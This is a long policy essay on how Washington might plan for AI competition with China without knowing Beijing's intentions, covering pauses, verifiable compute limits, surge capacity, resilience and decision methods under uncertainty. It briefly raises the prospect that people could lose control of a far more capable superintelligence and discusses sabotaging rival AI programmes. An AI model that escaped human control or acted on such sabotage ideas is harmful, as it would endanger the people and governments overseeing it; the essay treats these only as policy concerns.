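President Trump gave a different reason after his September summit with Xi in Washington. He said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that the Chinese "want to stop our progress" because America was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His objection is that Beijing would like a pause, and the other is that Beijing would keep going during one. Both would be true if Beijing wanted only the Americans to stop.

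How much a one-sided pause would harm the United States depends on the size of its lead, which Trump put at a year or a year and a half, perhaps two. Suppose the real lead is seven months and American laboratories stop for three. If Chinese laboratories carry on at full speed, the lead shrinks to four months. They would probably slow down without new American models to copy, and if they worked at half speed, the lead would shrink only to five and a half months. If Trump is right about a year and a half, a three-month pause would leave at least fifteen months. Trump rejected a pause, although his own estimate of the lead implies that one would be less harmful. He could reply that every month counts, since he also holds that "whoever wins SI wins", a remark that Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reported in November. SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.

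Meanwhile, the two governments talked about AI accidents. On 20 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week the presidents agreed to set up an incident channel and to hold an AI dialogue in November. On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

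Six days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese laboratories rent and depend on for computing. The state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi still called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated that AI must always remain under human control.

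Bessent announced the main result the next day, an agreement between Trump and Xi that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, which Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between the two positions. Chinese officials may well see one. Much as Trump suspects Chinese motives, they could suspect that Americans who talk about shared risks while cutting off chips only want to make their lead permanent.

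Under the maxim, the United States should not rely on promises like the agreement on human control of military AI. The two governments did not put it in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and outsiders could hardly check it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. A person might then approve every strike, as the presidents promised, without exercising any independent judgment.

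By then Alexandr Wang, a prominent advocate of racing, sounded less sure. In January 2025, as head of Scale AI, he had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war. On 22 November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he published an essay saying it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared it and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She still needs an answer to the objection about China. As far as the public record shows, neither president had asked the other for a pause that both could check, so nobody had tested the objection.

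### Stopping China by force

The most extreme way to plan against a capability is to destroy it. In his CNAS report, Jacob Stokes recommends an exercise in which officials would work out when and how they might block a Chinese AGI programme, though this would not be a plan of attack. He also advises preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and he wants diplomatic channels with Beijing. Other American strategists have proposed a kind of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each power would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, starting with covert action and cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres.

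Any such policy needs a trigger, which is a problem if AGI arrives gradually, as Stokes thinks it may. In the earlier example of warning indicators, a president who bombed a data centre after two independent alarms would still have almost a one in four chance of attacking a nuclear-armed country over something harmless. The attack might also fail, since the model's weights could be on a portable drive and the chips could be rented ones in Malaysia. China could retaliate against American data centres or the Taiwanese factories that make most American AI chips, which might start a war. Even preparing for a strike would give Beijing a reason to scatter and hide its clusters, which would make the alarms less reliable.

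American officials have faced this choice with China before. In 1963 and 1964 they considered attacking its nuclear sites, at a time when Mao was talking with alarming ease about surviving a nuclear war. President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb the following month. It then kept a fairly small arsenal for decades. Acting on the worst assumptions about Mao would have meant starting a war to prevent something the United States proved able to live with. Capabilities that officials consider unacceptable sometimes come to be seen as ordinary, though this precedent will not be decisive for officials who expect AGI to be far more dangerous than a few dozen warheads.

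### Limits that both sides can check

Washington could also try to limit something that both it and Beijing can count. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of land-based missile launchers, which satellites could see, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Neither had to trust the other's stated aims. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. The Cipher Brief's contributor thinks arms control is a better precedent for AI than the Manhattan Project.

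The closest AI equivalent of a launcher is a large cluster of chips. Suppose both governments agreed to declare every data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 7,000 advanced chips, and to let inspectors check that nobody was training a model above an agreed size. A government that wanted to cheat with 100,000 chips would have to hide about 140 megawatts. If it used three undeclared sites and the other side had a 30 percent chance a year of finding each, the chance of finding at least one within a year would be 66 percent. If the chance for each site were 10 percent, the combined chance would be 27 percent. The government could stay below the declaration threshold by spreading the chips among fifteen sites, but training would be less efficient because distant chips exchange data slowly. Inspectors would only need to catch large violations early enough for the other side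 to respond.

Verifying what happens inside a data center is hard because inspectors would face the secrecy problem that Vaynman and Volpe raised in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Engineers have proposed devices that would record how much computing a chip had done without revealing what it computed, but no government has yet relied on one in a treaty.

A limit on chips would also push both countries towards better training methods, which inspectors cannot count. Similarly, after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers in 1972, both put more warheads on each missile. Because American laboratories have so much more compute than Chinese ones, an equal cap on total compute would either remove the American advantage or be too high to restrain China. A cap on the size of any single training run would be easier to negotiate, because the Americans could still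 use their extra chips to serve customers and run smaller experiments.

Testing models is a more modest start, and Bessent's planned dialogue already covers it. American testers can download and test many of the best Chinese models, but the best American models are closed to Chinese testers. According to The Cipher Brief, the Chinese government already reviews models before their release. Officials from both countries could therefore compare methods, though neither side would learn much about a model the other kept secret.

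Intentions would still matter under a treaty, because either government could leave it. But a government that left would need months to assemble the chips for a larger training run, and the other would know that the limits no longer held. Offering inspections would also test the claim that China will not stop, at little risk to the United States if the limits applied only once both sides had accepted them. A refusal would be better evidence that China was racing than what the commissioners published in 2024, though not proof, since Beijing guards its secrets anyway.

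## Can surge capacity replace racing?

A government that distrusts Chinese promises but doesn't want to race can prepare to expand its AI effort quickly, then expand it only if a warning comes. The resources and legal powers it assembles in advance are its surge capacity. This approach accepts that Xi could order a crash programme in a day, without assuming he has ordered one.

Whether it works depends mostly on timing. Counting in months from the day the rival starts, a surge comes early enough if

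Detection time + build time ≤ rival's time to a breakthrough + tolerable delay

Tolerable delay is how far behind a rival a country could finish without lasting harm. Suppose the United States can tolerate no delay, and a rival needs 18 months to build a capability. If Washington detects the effort in month 6 and takes 9 months to build its own, it finishes in month 15, 3 months before the rival. If it detects the effort in month 12, it finishes in month 21, 3 months too late. An unprepared government that needed 24 months would be too late even if it detected the effort on the first day.

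Detection here has to mean when leaders act on a warning. By that measure, Israel detected the Egyptian attack of 1973 only about ten hours before it began.

### Earlier plans to mobilise

American industry was so slow to start in the First World War that American troops fought largely with French and British guns. In 1920 Congress gave the War Department the peacetime job of planning industrial mobilisation. Officers surveyed thousands of factories to work out what each could make, and the department finished its first full plan in 1930. The planners expected to put it into effect on a single day, when war began. But the United States rearmed gradually from 1940, while still at peace, and President Roosevelt set the plan aside.

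Smaller measures did better. In 1938 Congress approved "educational orders", small contracts that paid firms to learn how to make a weapon. Winchester won one for 500 of the Army's new M1 rifles in 1939 and was producing them in quantity before Pearl Harbor. British and French orders for aircraft also paid for new American factories before the American government needed them. But building from nothing was slow even with almost unlimited money. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941, and the plant didn't reach its full rate of about one bomber an hour until 1944.

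Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months after North Korea invaded the South. The Act let the president require suppliers to fill military orders first, and offer loans and purchase guarantees to companies that built new capacity. In the 1950s the guarantees helped to double American aluminium output and create a titanium industry, because producers could afford to build when they knew the government would buy any unsold metal.

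Later presidents have used the Act for many other purposes. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that it has become a general tool of economic intervention that both parties use to subsidise favoured industries. President Trump invoked it for munitions in June 2026 and for oil in October, blaming shortages partly on long lead times and permitting (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). Fuel analysts expected little from the oil order. Tom Kloza of Gulf Oil said there was "no slack in U.S. refining" and that refineries take months to bring units back into service (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*). The Act can redirect scarce goods within days, but it can't quickly increase their supply.

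The closest precedent for an AI surge is "reconstitution". On 2 August 1990, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would keep smaller forces and build wholly new ones if the Soviet threat returned. He relied on a form of the timing condition, reasoning that the Soviets would take so long to rebuild that the Americans could match them in time. Iraq invaded Kuwait the same day, and the United States responded with forces it already had, because there is no time to build new ones when a threat comes without warning.

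The Soviet threat did not return, so nobody tested reconstitution as Bush had described it. Planners kept the idea of rebuilding but lost much of the capacity to do it. By the Pentagon's count, mergers reduced its main aerospace and defence contractors from 51 to 5 over the next three decades. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American factories were making about 14,000 large artillery shells a month. The Army aimed for 100,000 a month by late 2025 but fell far short.

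### What an AI surge would need

The lead times below are rough estimates. The third column assumes that officials have already done the preparation.

| Component | Lead time without preparation | Lead time with preparation | Does private spending supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1–2 years for a large new cluster, longer for a chip factory | Days to weeks, by borrowing chips in use | Yes, in huge amounts, but it serves customers |
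| Power and sites | 2–5 years or more for a grid connection | 6–12 months on an approved site | Largely, for the companies' own use |
| Contracts to claim capacity | 3–6 months | Days | No |
| Legal authority | Days for a priority order, a year or more for a new law | Days | No |
| Cleared staff | 8–12 months | Weeks | It supplies the people, but few of the clearances |
| Secured models | 2 years or more | Already in place | Partly |

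Buying spare chips would be wasteful. If an advanced chip rents for $2 an hour, leaving 100,000 of them idle for a year would forgo about $1.75 billion in rent, and the chips would soon be out of date. A retainer of a tenth of that would cost $175 million, and the chips could be rented out until the government needed them.

Since the early 1950s, airlines have promised the Pentagon aircraft in an emergency in return for a share of its peacetime business. Commanders can call up the aircraft in three stages, according to the size of the crisis. Airlines carried most of the American troops who flew to the Gulf War. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended similar agreements with cloud companies, to give the Pentagon priority access to computing in a national emergency.

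Borrowed compute could matter a lot. If the strongest American laboratory had a quarter of the country's frontier compute and the government lent it the rest, its compute would quadruple, and by the earlier arithmetic it would gain about six and a half months of progress. The practical gain would be smaller, for the same reasons as in China, and the other laboratories' customers would lose their service.

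To borrow chips, officials must know who has them. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh proposes a registry of the location and owner of every large AI chip. He thinks the government could probably already require American companies to provide this information under the Defense Production Act. The registry would also help inspectors verify a limit on training, so it would be useful whether relations with Beijing improved or worsened. Marsh's other main proposal would make a surge harder. He wants engineers to develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Once installed under an agreement with China, this equipment would have to be removed before the chips could be used in a large training run.

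Power is the slowest physical component. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days, largely because it took over an empty factory and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. Washington is trying to make such speed normal. The Action Plan's measures include new exemptions from environmental review and quicker permits for data centres and energy projects, according to *Winning the AI Race* by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants faster American AI development. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) noted in late October that Congress still had permitting legislation to finish.

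When companies are desperate for land with electrical power, they fill it quickly. If private firms take the government's approved sites, those sites will be busy with commercial work when a warning comes. Officials will then need a clause in the leases that lets them claim the machines. Without one, faster permits only speed up the private race.

*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a January memo to the president from the think tank SCSP, proposed a large cluster on a military base near Washington, under a general, because military engineers and rapid permitting would speed construction. SCSP wanted the cluster built immediately to win the competition with China. A version with permits, foundations and a grid connection, but no chips, would be a hedge. SCSP's proposed national infrastructure bank, which would offer cheap loans and guarantees, could finance either plan.

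The legal authority for a surge is uncertain. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president may be able to put all AGI development into one government project by using the Defense Production Act's powers to compel contracts and control supplies, but no president has tried this. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A president who merged rival laboratories on a loose reading of the Act could also lose in court while the surge was under way.

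Congress could pass a law in advance that let the government consolidate compute. Marsh sees a case for such a law because a stronger American position might make Beijing more willing to make a deal. But he worries that it would also make racing more attractive to Washington and leave both countries feeling less safe. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, prefer to start with powers that commit the government to less, such as reporting requirements, whistleblower protections and the capacity to test models. They argue that institutions take so long to build that a government that waits for certainty will probably act too late. They expect the cost to fall mainly on taxpayers rather than AI companies, though that would change once the government used its powers to take chips.

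The government can't use the Defense Production Act to compel people to work, because the Act's power to force contracts excludes employment contracts. An engineer who dislikes the national project can resign. Those who agree to join may wait eight months or more for a top-secret clearance, so clearing them in advance would probably save more time per dollar than any other measure in the table. Marsh suggests reviving the National Defense Executive Reserve, under which the government can enrol civilians in peacetime and call on them in an emergency. The Army tried something similar in June 2025, when it made reserve officers of four technology executives, including one from Meta and one from OpenAI.

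Officials would also need outside organisations they trust. Under Executive Order 14409, the government tests AI models against classified benchmarks and names some organisations "trusted partners". A policy proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that nobody has set criteria for becoming one. It recommends that the Pentagon use federally funded research centres, where many staff already hold clearances, as assessors.

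A surge gains little if China can copy the result, so security matters. Marsh thinks data centres that could resist a foreign state's spies would massively reduce the risk of theft. He still hesitates to recommend them, because poor security lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are doing, and a laboratory that outsiders can't see into might automate its research in secret. That is a fair worry about private companies, but a weaker one if government inspectors work inside the laboratories.

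Most of these preparations can go on at the same time, so the slowest one sets the build time. If compute takes 1 month, clearances 2, power 9 and security 18, the surge takes 18 months, and spending another billion dollars to cut power to 6 months would not shorten it. Washington has put most of its effort into permits and power, which companies want anyway. Clearances, security and contracts to claim capacity have no similar corporate lobby, and private spending will not supply them.

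### Know-how, speed and July 1914

A government can store machines more easily than skill. In about 1989, American weapons makers stopped producing a classified material code-named Fogbank. When the government needed more in the 2000s to refurbish warheads, few records remained and almost all the experts had retired or left. Relearning the process caused long delays and cost tens of millions of dollars. The Clinton administration had already seen this danger in submarine building, and decided to build a third Seawolf that it did not immediately need, largely to keep a shipyard and its workers in practice.

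AI skill would fade faster than shipbuilding skill, since a researcher who left the field for two years would return to unfamiliar methods. The United States avoids this problem now only because private laboratories keep their teams busy. Surge capacity could therefore replace a government sprint, but it depends on the commercial race and would shrink if investors lost interest. Washington could then pay some laboratories to keep their researchers working, as it paid for the submarine to preserve shipbuilding skill.

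Faster progress is harder to prepare for. Suppose AI does more of its own research and the rival's 18 months become 9. Detection in month 6 would then leave the United States 3 months to respond. It could still borrow chips and call up staff who already have clearances, but a 9-month build or a new data centre would finish too late. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a review by Fist, Khan and colleagues of an open letter urging governments to slow frontier AI, accepts that there is empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. If that progress comes, officials should spend more on claims to existing capacity and less on future sites.

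Having less time before AGI also weakens agreements. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, Tobias Sytsma and a colleague model two rivals that can comply with a limit, race openly or cheat in secret in each period until AGI arrives. They find that verification deters cheating less as AGI seems closer, because less time remains to punish it. A surge is one possible punishment, and a country that can start one in weeks can keep that threat credible for longer than a country that needs two years.

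Mobilising can also frighten a rival into acting. On 30 July 1914, after Austria-Hungary had attacked Serbia, Tsar Nicholas II ordered Russia's general mobilisation. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia's slow mobilisation was complete, so every day of Russian preparation made the German plan less likely to succeed. On 1 August, Germany declared war on Russia. Nicholas had first wanted to mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone, but his generals had no workable plan for that and thought improvising one would wreck the full mobilisation. Kaiser Wilhelm II then asked to send his army only east, and his chief of staff told him this was impossible.

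Suddenly pooling American laboratories' chips could provoke Beijing as much as a sprint could, a danger that Jim Mitre, a RAND vice-president, raised in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). A surge would at least come after evidence of a Chinese effort, but the evidence could be wrong, and a false alarm might start the race. Leaders would have more time than they had in 1914, since a pooled cluster takes months to produce anything dangerous. They could use that time if the surge had stages, as the Pentagon's call-up of commercial airlines does. Officials could begin with clearances and extra intelligence, borrow a tenth of the promised compute next, and merge laboratories only on much stronger evidence. They could also tell Beijing about the stages in advance.

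### Riding out a breakthrough

RAND's Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to depend less on reaching AGI in time. Their Rideout strategy of April 2026, which takes its name from nuclear strategy, relies on resilience and defences so that leaders keep their options however AGI arrives. On the podcast episode RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller recalled that in the 1950s both superpowers feared a disarming surprise attack. By the late 1960s, each had enough weapons that could survive one, and crises became less intense. Frelinger said leaders could then make a mistake without it being "a completely life-or-death one".

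In the timing condition, monitoring shortens detection, surge capacity shortens the build, and rideout raises the tolerable delay. If Washington notices in month 12 and finishes 3 months late, the surge would still arrive just in time if the American power grid and hospitals could withstand attacks by the new Chinese system for those 3 months. Rideout also helps if the warning never comes, since a hardened power grid works without one. It also protects against terrorists and accidents, which a faster American laboratory might not.

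Frelinger and Mueller compare AI competition to shooting unmapped rapids, where much of the task is to stay afloat. They expect AI to advance unevenly, over a longer period than many people imagine, and their case depends heavily on this. If the first country to build AGI could quickly extend its lead and disarm its rivals, a few months of resilience would only postpone defeat. Fearon's doubts about disarming strikes support the military part of their case. Even so, resilience takes time to build. Utilities need years to replace old control systems, and vaccine makers can't stockpile doses against a pathogen that nobody has designed yet.

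Mazarr, another RAND researcher, proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Washington and Beijing combine resilience with formal promises not to attack each other's AI programmes. He rejects threats of sabotage, partly because he expects superintelligence to come through "a thousand incremental steps". If China's progress were that gradual, surge capacity would also be harder to use, because officials might never see one event that justified merging the laboratories. They could still take smaller steps as evidence accumulated, which is another reason to plan the surge in stages.

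Mazarr also wants to hide and disperse parts of the American AI industry so that no single attack could destroy it. Dispersal makes sense for that purpose, but hiding creates problems he does not address. Chinese analysts who can't find American data centres may suspect a secret programme, and inspectors couldn't verify a limit on clusters whose locations were secret. Backup power, spare transformers and copies of important models at several declared sites would protect the industry without hiding its size.

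## How can a strategy be chosen without knowing China's intentions?

Monitoring, surge capacity and stronger defences all cost money that the United States could spend on an immediate race to AGI, or on putting existing AI to work in factories and hospitals. The best way to spend it seems to depend on what Beijing wants, and the available estimates of that are vague. Officials can still choose sensibly by comparing how each policy would turn out under each possible Chinese aim, and then working out how wrong their estimates would have to be for another policy to be better.

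### Three policies and two Chinas

Suppose the American government can race, focus only on applications, or hedge by promoting applications while paying for monitoring, surge capacity and resilience. China, meanwhile, is either racing or not. The losses below are illustrative and include everything the United States would rather avoid, such as wasted money, accidents and the lasting harm of coming second.

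| Policy | Loss if China races | Loss if China does not | Regret if China races | Regret if China does not | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Applications only | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Hedge | 40 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Regret is how much worse the chosen policy does than the best policy would have done in the same circumstances. If China races, the best available policy loses 20, so a government that hedged and lost 40 has a regret of 20. The statistician L. J. Savage suggested choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Here that is the hedge, even though it is not the best policy for either of China's possible aims.

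Officials willing to put a probability p on a Chinese race can compare average losses instead. Racing loses 50 − 30p on average, applications alone lose 100p, and the hedge loses 10 + 30p. The hedge is best whenever p lies between about 14 and 67 percent, so two officials who put the chance at 20 and 60 percent should choose the same policy. Even the intelligence agencies' "unlikely", which covers 20 to 45 percent, would be precise enough to justify the hedge.

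A planner who took the maxim literally would look only at the column in which China races and choose to race, because 20 is the smallest loss there. But an American race loses the most, 50, when China is not racing, so racing does not prepare for the worst, as people claim it does. A planner who wanted to minimize the largest possible loss would hedge, since the hedge never loses more than 40.

Better intelligence about China's aims would still be valuable. At a probability of 40 percent, the hedge loses 22 on average. A government that knew China's aim would race when China raced and otherwise stick to applications, and it would lose only 8 on average. Perfect knowledge would therefore reduce the average loss by 14.

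The hedge also depends on a warning arriving in time for a surge. If the warning fails and the hedge loses 90 when China races, the hedge is not the best policy at any probability of a Chinese race. When that probability is about 38 percent, racing and applications alone each lose about 38 on average, while the hedge loses 41. The hedge's maximum regret also rises to 70, so Savage's rule would then favour racing.

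### Searching for futures that break a strategy

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), presents a method for making decisions under "deep uncertainty". This is when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely different events are, or which outcomes are desirable. All three conditions apply to AGI. The method, robust decision-making, is built around finding the weaknesses in a strategy. It looks for a policy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, rather than for the best policy.

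The analysts first list the policies a government could choose, the uncertain facts outside its control, and the measures by which different people would judge the result. They then write a computer program that links these and run it for hundreds or even millions of combinations, calculating the regret of every policy in each one. They pick a promising policy and use the computer to search for futures in which it does badly. Then they redesign the policy to handle those futures and search again.

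Lempert and colleagues tried this approach on a century of economic growth and pollution. Their first candidate strategy made economies cleaner by a fixed extra percentage point a year. It did well in almost every scenario when they judged it by living standards in rich countries. When they also counted poor countries and the environment, it failed badly in scenarios where growth outpaced the clean-up, and no other fixed rate did well in every scenario.

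They next tried a ten-year pollution target. The computer found a future in which cleaner production in poor countries cost about ten times as much as it had historically, and governments kept to the target while those countries' economies collapsed. So the analysts added a safety valve that relaxed the policy once it cost more than 1 percent of national income. This version had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures.

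They brought in probabilities only at this point. Most decision analysis starts by asking experts how likely each possible future is, then calculates the best policy from their answers. Lempert and colleagues instead calculated how likely the 51 bad futures would have to be before some other policy became the better choice. Officials can then debate that one probability instead of dozens.

The 14 and 67 percent thresholds above are a small example of this approach, and the American hedge can be tested and repaired the same way. Suppose the warning works half the time, so that the hedge loses 65 on average when China races. The hedge is then the best choice if the probability that China races is between about 22 and 47 percent. Under Savage's rule, it beats racing if the warning works more than 40 percent of the time.

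An official who doubts that the warning is even that reliable could change the hedge. Suppose extra defences for power grids and hospitals cost 5 in every future but cut the total loss after a missed warning from 90 to 65.

| Policy | China races, warning works | China races, warning fails | China does not race | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Applications only | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
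| Original hedge | 40 | 90 | 10 | 70 |
| Hedge with extra defences | 45 | 65 | 15 | 45 |

The redesigned hedge now has the smallest maximum regret. Even if the warning never works, the hedge is the best policy when the chance of a Chinese race is between 30 and 44 percent. If the warning would have worked anyway, the government has wasted 5. This example puts numbers on Frelinger and Mueller's case for resilience.

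A real study would vary far more than this, including how fast AI improves, how easily rivals copy it and how much a surge would cost. It would also need a believable model of how these factors interact. Economists have long records of growth and pollution, but nobody has a record of a race to AGI. Lempert and colleagues recommend keeping doubtful futures in the analysis at first, because omitting a future is more dangerous than including an implausible one. With AGI, that advice could admit almost any future, so the researchers would have to decide which ones to exclude, and their own views about AI would affect the result.

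### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

Officials without such a program can use a simpler method that RAND developed for the US Army as the Cold War ended. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes how planners can start with an existing plan and identify the beliefs about the future it depends on. An assumption is important if finding it false would force the organisation to change its plans significantly. Dewar's later book of the same name calls such assumptions "load-bearing". Planners then identify which of these could fail within the period the plan covers.

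For each vulnerable assumption, they define three things. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption becoming more or less likely to fail. Shaping actions try to prevent the failure, or to bring it about if the planners would welcome it. Hedging actions prepare the organisation for a failure it cannot prevent. Applied to American AI policy, the method might produce something like this:

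| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is not racing to AGI | Officials give one laboratory priority on the national computing network for months | Offer limits on training that both sides can check | Clear engineers for secret work now |
| Chinese models stay about half a year behind | A Chinese model beats the best American one on non-public tests | Protect American models from theft and distillation | Strengthen power grids and hospitals |
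| American companies keep investing heavily | Several of them cut their spending plans at once | Buy more computing power for public agencies | Draft contracts that would keep research teams together |

Good signposts are hard to find because they must be clear and difficult for a rival to fake. Dewar and colleagues considered the assumption that the US Army would keep its leading role in maintaining global stability, and looked for a signpost that the United Nations was taking over. They decided that even UN intervention in the next seven conflicts would not be conclusive. They could only count cases for and against, and use judgement. AI planners would have the same trouble with Chinese speeches about AGI.

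The Army's planners also had to stop experts from extending current trends. They asked 16 people at RAND to imagine waking after 30 years asleep and having to guess what the Army now did. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions. The questions showed what the experts thought might change, such as whether other countries had a military force that could threaten the United States, or whether the Army had taken on more work at home. An official planning for AI could ask Chinese and American specialists for their ten questions about 2036 to learn what they think might change.

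Dewar and colleagues take an example about the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell from a book on planning by Peter Schwartz. In the early 1980s Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the North Atlantic. The project was based on the assumption that gas prices would stay high, partly because European countries informally limited Soviet oil and gas to 35 percent of their markets. Shell's planners reasoned that a Soviet government that wanted to open up to the West would need reformers, so they made a list of likely ones, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

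Shell had meanwhile worked harder to cut the cost of the platform and had avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When prices collapsed, it could buy oil reserves for half what they had cost six months before. Shell's planners did not have to predict the reforms to profit from these precautions, because cutting costs would have been worthwhile anyway. But people tell this story because it ended well, and it doesn't show how many of Shell's other scenarios led to wasted effort.

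Dewar and colleagues also explain how to decide which precautions need to start now. A precaution can wait if planners expect a warning early enough to act on it, or if they could act quickly even after the assumption had failed without warning. Any other precaution should at least be a candidate for immediate action. By this test, Washington can leave borrowing chips until later, but it should probably start now on security clearances and protection for model weights.

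Unlike the computer method, assumption-based planning can miss the harm done when several assumptions fail together. With ten vulnerable assumptions, there are 1,023 combinations in which at least one fails. Dewar and colleagues recommend studying each assumption separately, which leaves ten cases, though they accept that some combinations may matter. In the AI table, a Chinese race would be much more harmful if American investors had also lost interest, because there would be fewer chips and engineers to borrow for a surge. The two methods work well together, and Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes his method as now including assumption-based planning.

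### What it is worth to wait

A government that waits for a signpost is delaying a commitment, and economists have a way to value the delay. In finance, an option is the right to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. A real option is the right, bought in advance, to make or expand a commitment, such as a factory or a research programme, once more is known. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). It applies when investors cannot get their money back and can delay investing to learn more. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) thought most investments met both conditions.

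Suppose a large government AI programme costs 100. It returns 250 if China is racing and nothing if China is not, and the two are equally likely. The average return is 125, so committing now is worth 25. A finance ministry that approves any project whose expected benefits exceed its costs would go ahead.

Now suppose the government can wait until it learns what China is doing. Starting late costs more, say 120, and returns less, say 230, but the government pays only if it needs the programme. Half the time it gains 110, and half the time it spends nothing, so waiting is worth 55 on average, 30 more than committing now. The government should therefore be willing to pay up to 30 in advance for the surge capacity that makes the late start possible.

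*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) showed that the finance ministry's rule leaves out this value. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, it can be worth waiting until the benefits are twice the cost, and in this example they are only a quarter higher. Politicians make a similar mistake when they change a law before public opinion has settled, according to lecture notes from Aalto University. Congress would have made this mistake if it had voted for a national AGI programme in the week after DeepSeek's R1 upset the stock market.

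Waiting is not always better, and the example shows when it stops being so:

- If the chance that China is racing rises above about 71 percent, committing now is worth more, because the government will almost certainly need the programme and may as well buy it cheaply.
- If the warning arrives in time in fewer than about 45 percent of the cases in which China races, waiting is worth less than the 25 from committing now.
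- If a late start returns less than 170, committing now is also better.

People who believe in a decisive lead in effect claim that a late start would return far less than 170. People who expect gradual progress think it would return nearly as much as an early one. Their disagreement about whether to wait comes from these different estimates, so agreeing on China's intentions would not end it.

The theory also treats the money as what a government cannot recover, but an American programme would have other effects that were harder to reverse. If China turned out not to be racing, Washington could rent out or sell spare chips, but it could not easily undo the effect on Beijing of having launched a Manhattan Project for AI.

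### Eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the government, apply this sort of reasoning to American AI policy in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026). They say policy arguments about AI rest on unstated answers to three questions. Is AI heading for superintelligence, or will its progress be "bounded and jagged", meaning impressive but uneven and eventually limited? Are breakthroughs hard or easy for others to copy? Is China racing for the frontier or concentrating on adoption? Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds.

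The table shows how two policies would fare in their worlds, tight controls on chip exports and a crash government programme to build the most advanced AI. Sullivan and Feldman do not discuss chip controls in worlds 2, 4, 6 and 8, or a crash programme in the last three, so those entries extend their reasoning.

| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Tight chip controls | Crash government programme |
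|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Strong case | Possibly necessary |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Help protect the lead | Probably unnecessary |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Depends on why copying is easy | Little gain, since rivals copy the results |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Gain some time at best | Could start a race that spreads the technology |
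| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Useful, if American firms can still sell abroad | Steady long-term spending is better |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Useful but less urgent | Unnecessary |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Little benefit, and possibly harmful | Poor value |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Little benefit | Poor value |

A crash programme is clearly attractive in only one world out of eight. Chip controls help in at least the four worlds where copying is hard, so they are the more robust policy. They would probably do little harm in most of the others, though in world 7 American companies could lose foreign customers to Chinese ones. Sullivan held office when Washington imposed the chip controls in 2022, so readers may want to discount his enthusiasm for them a little. But the table's case for controls depends on how hard copying is, which others can examine.

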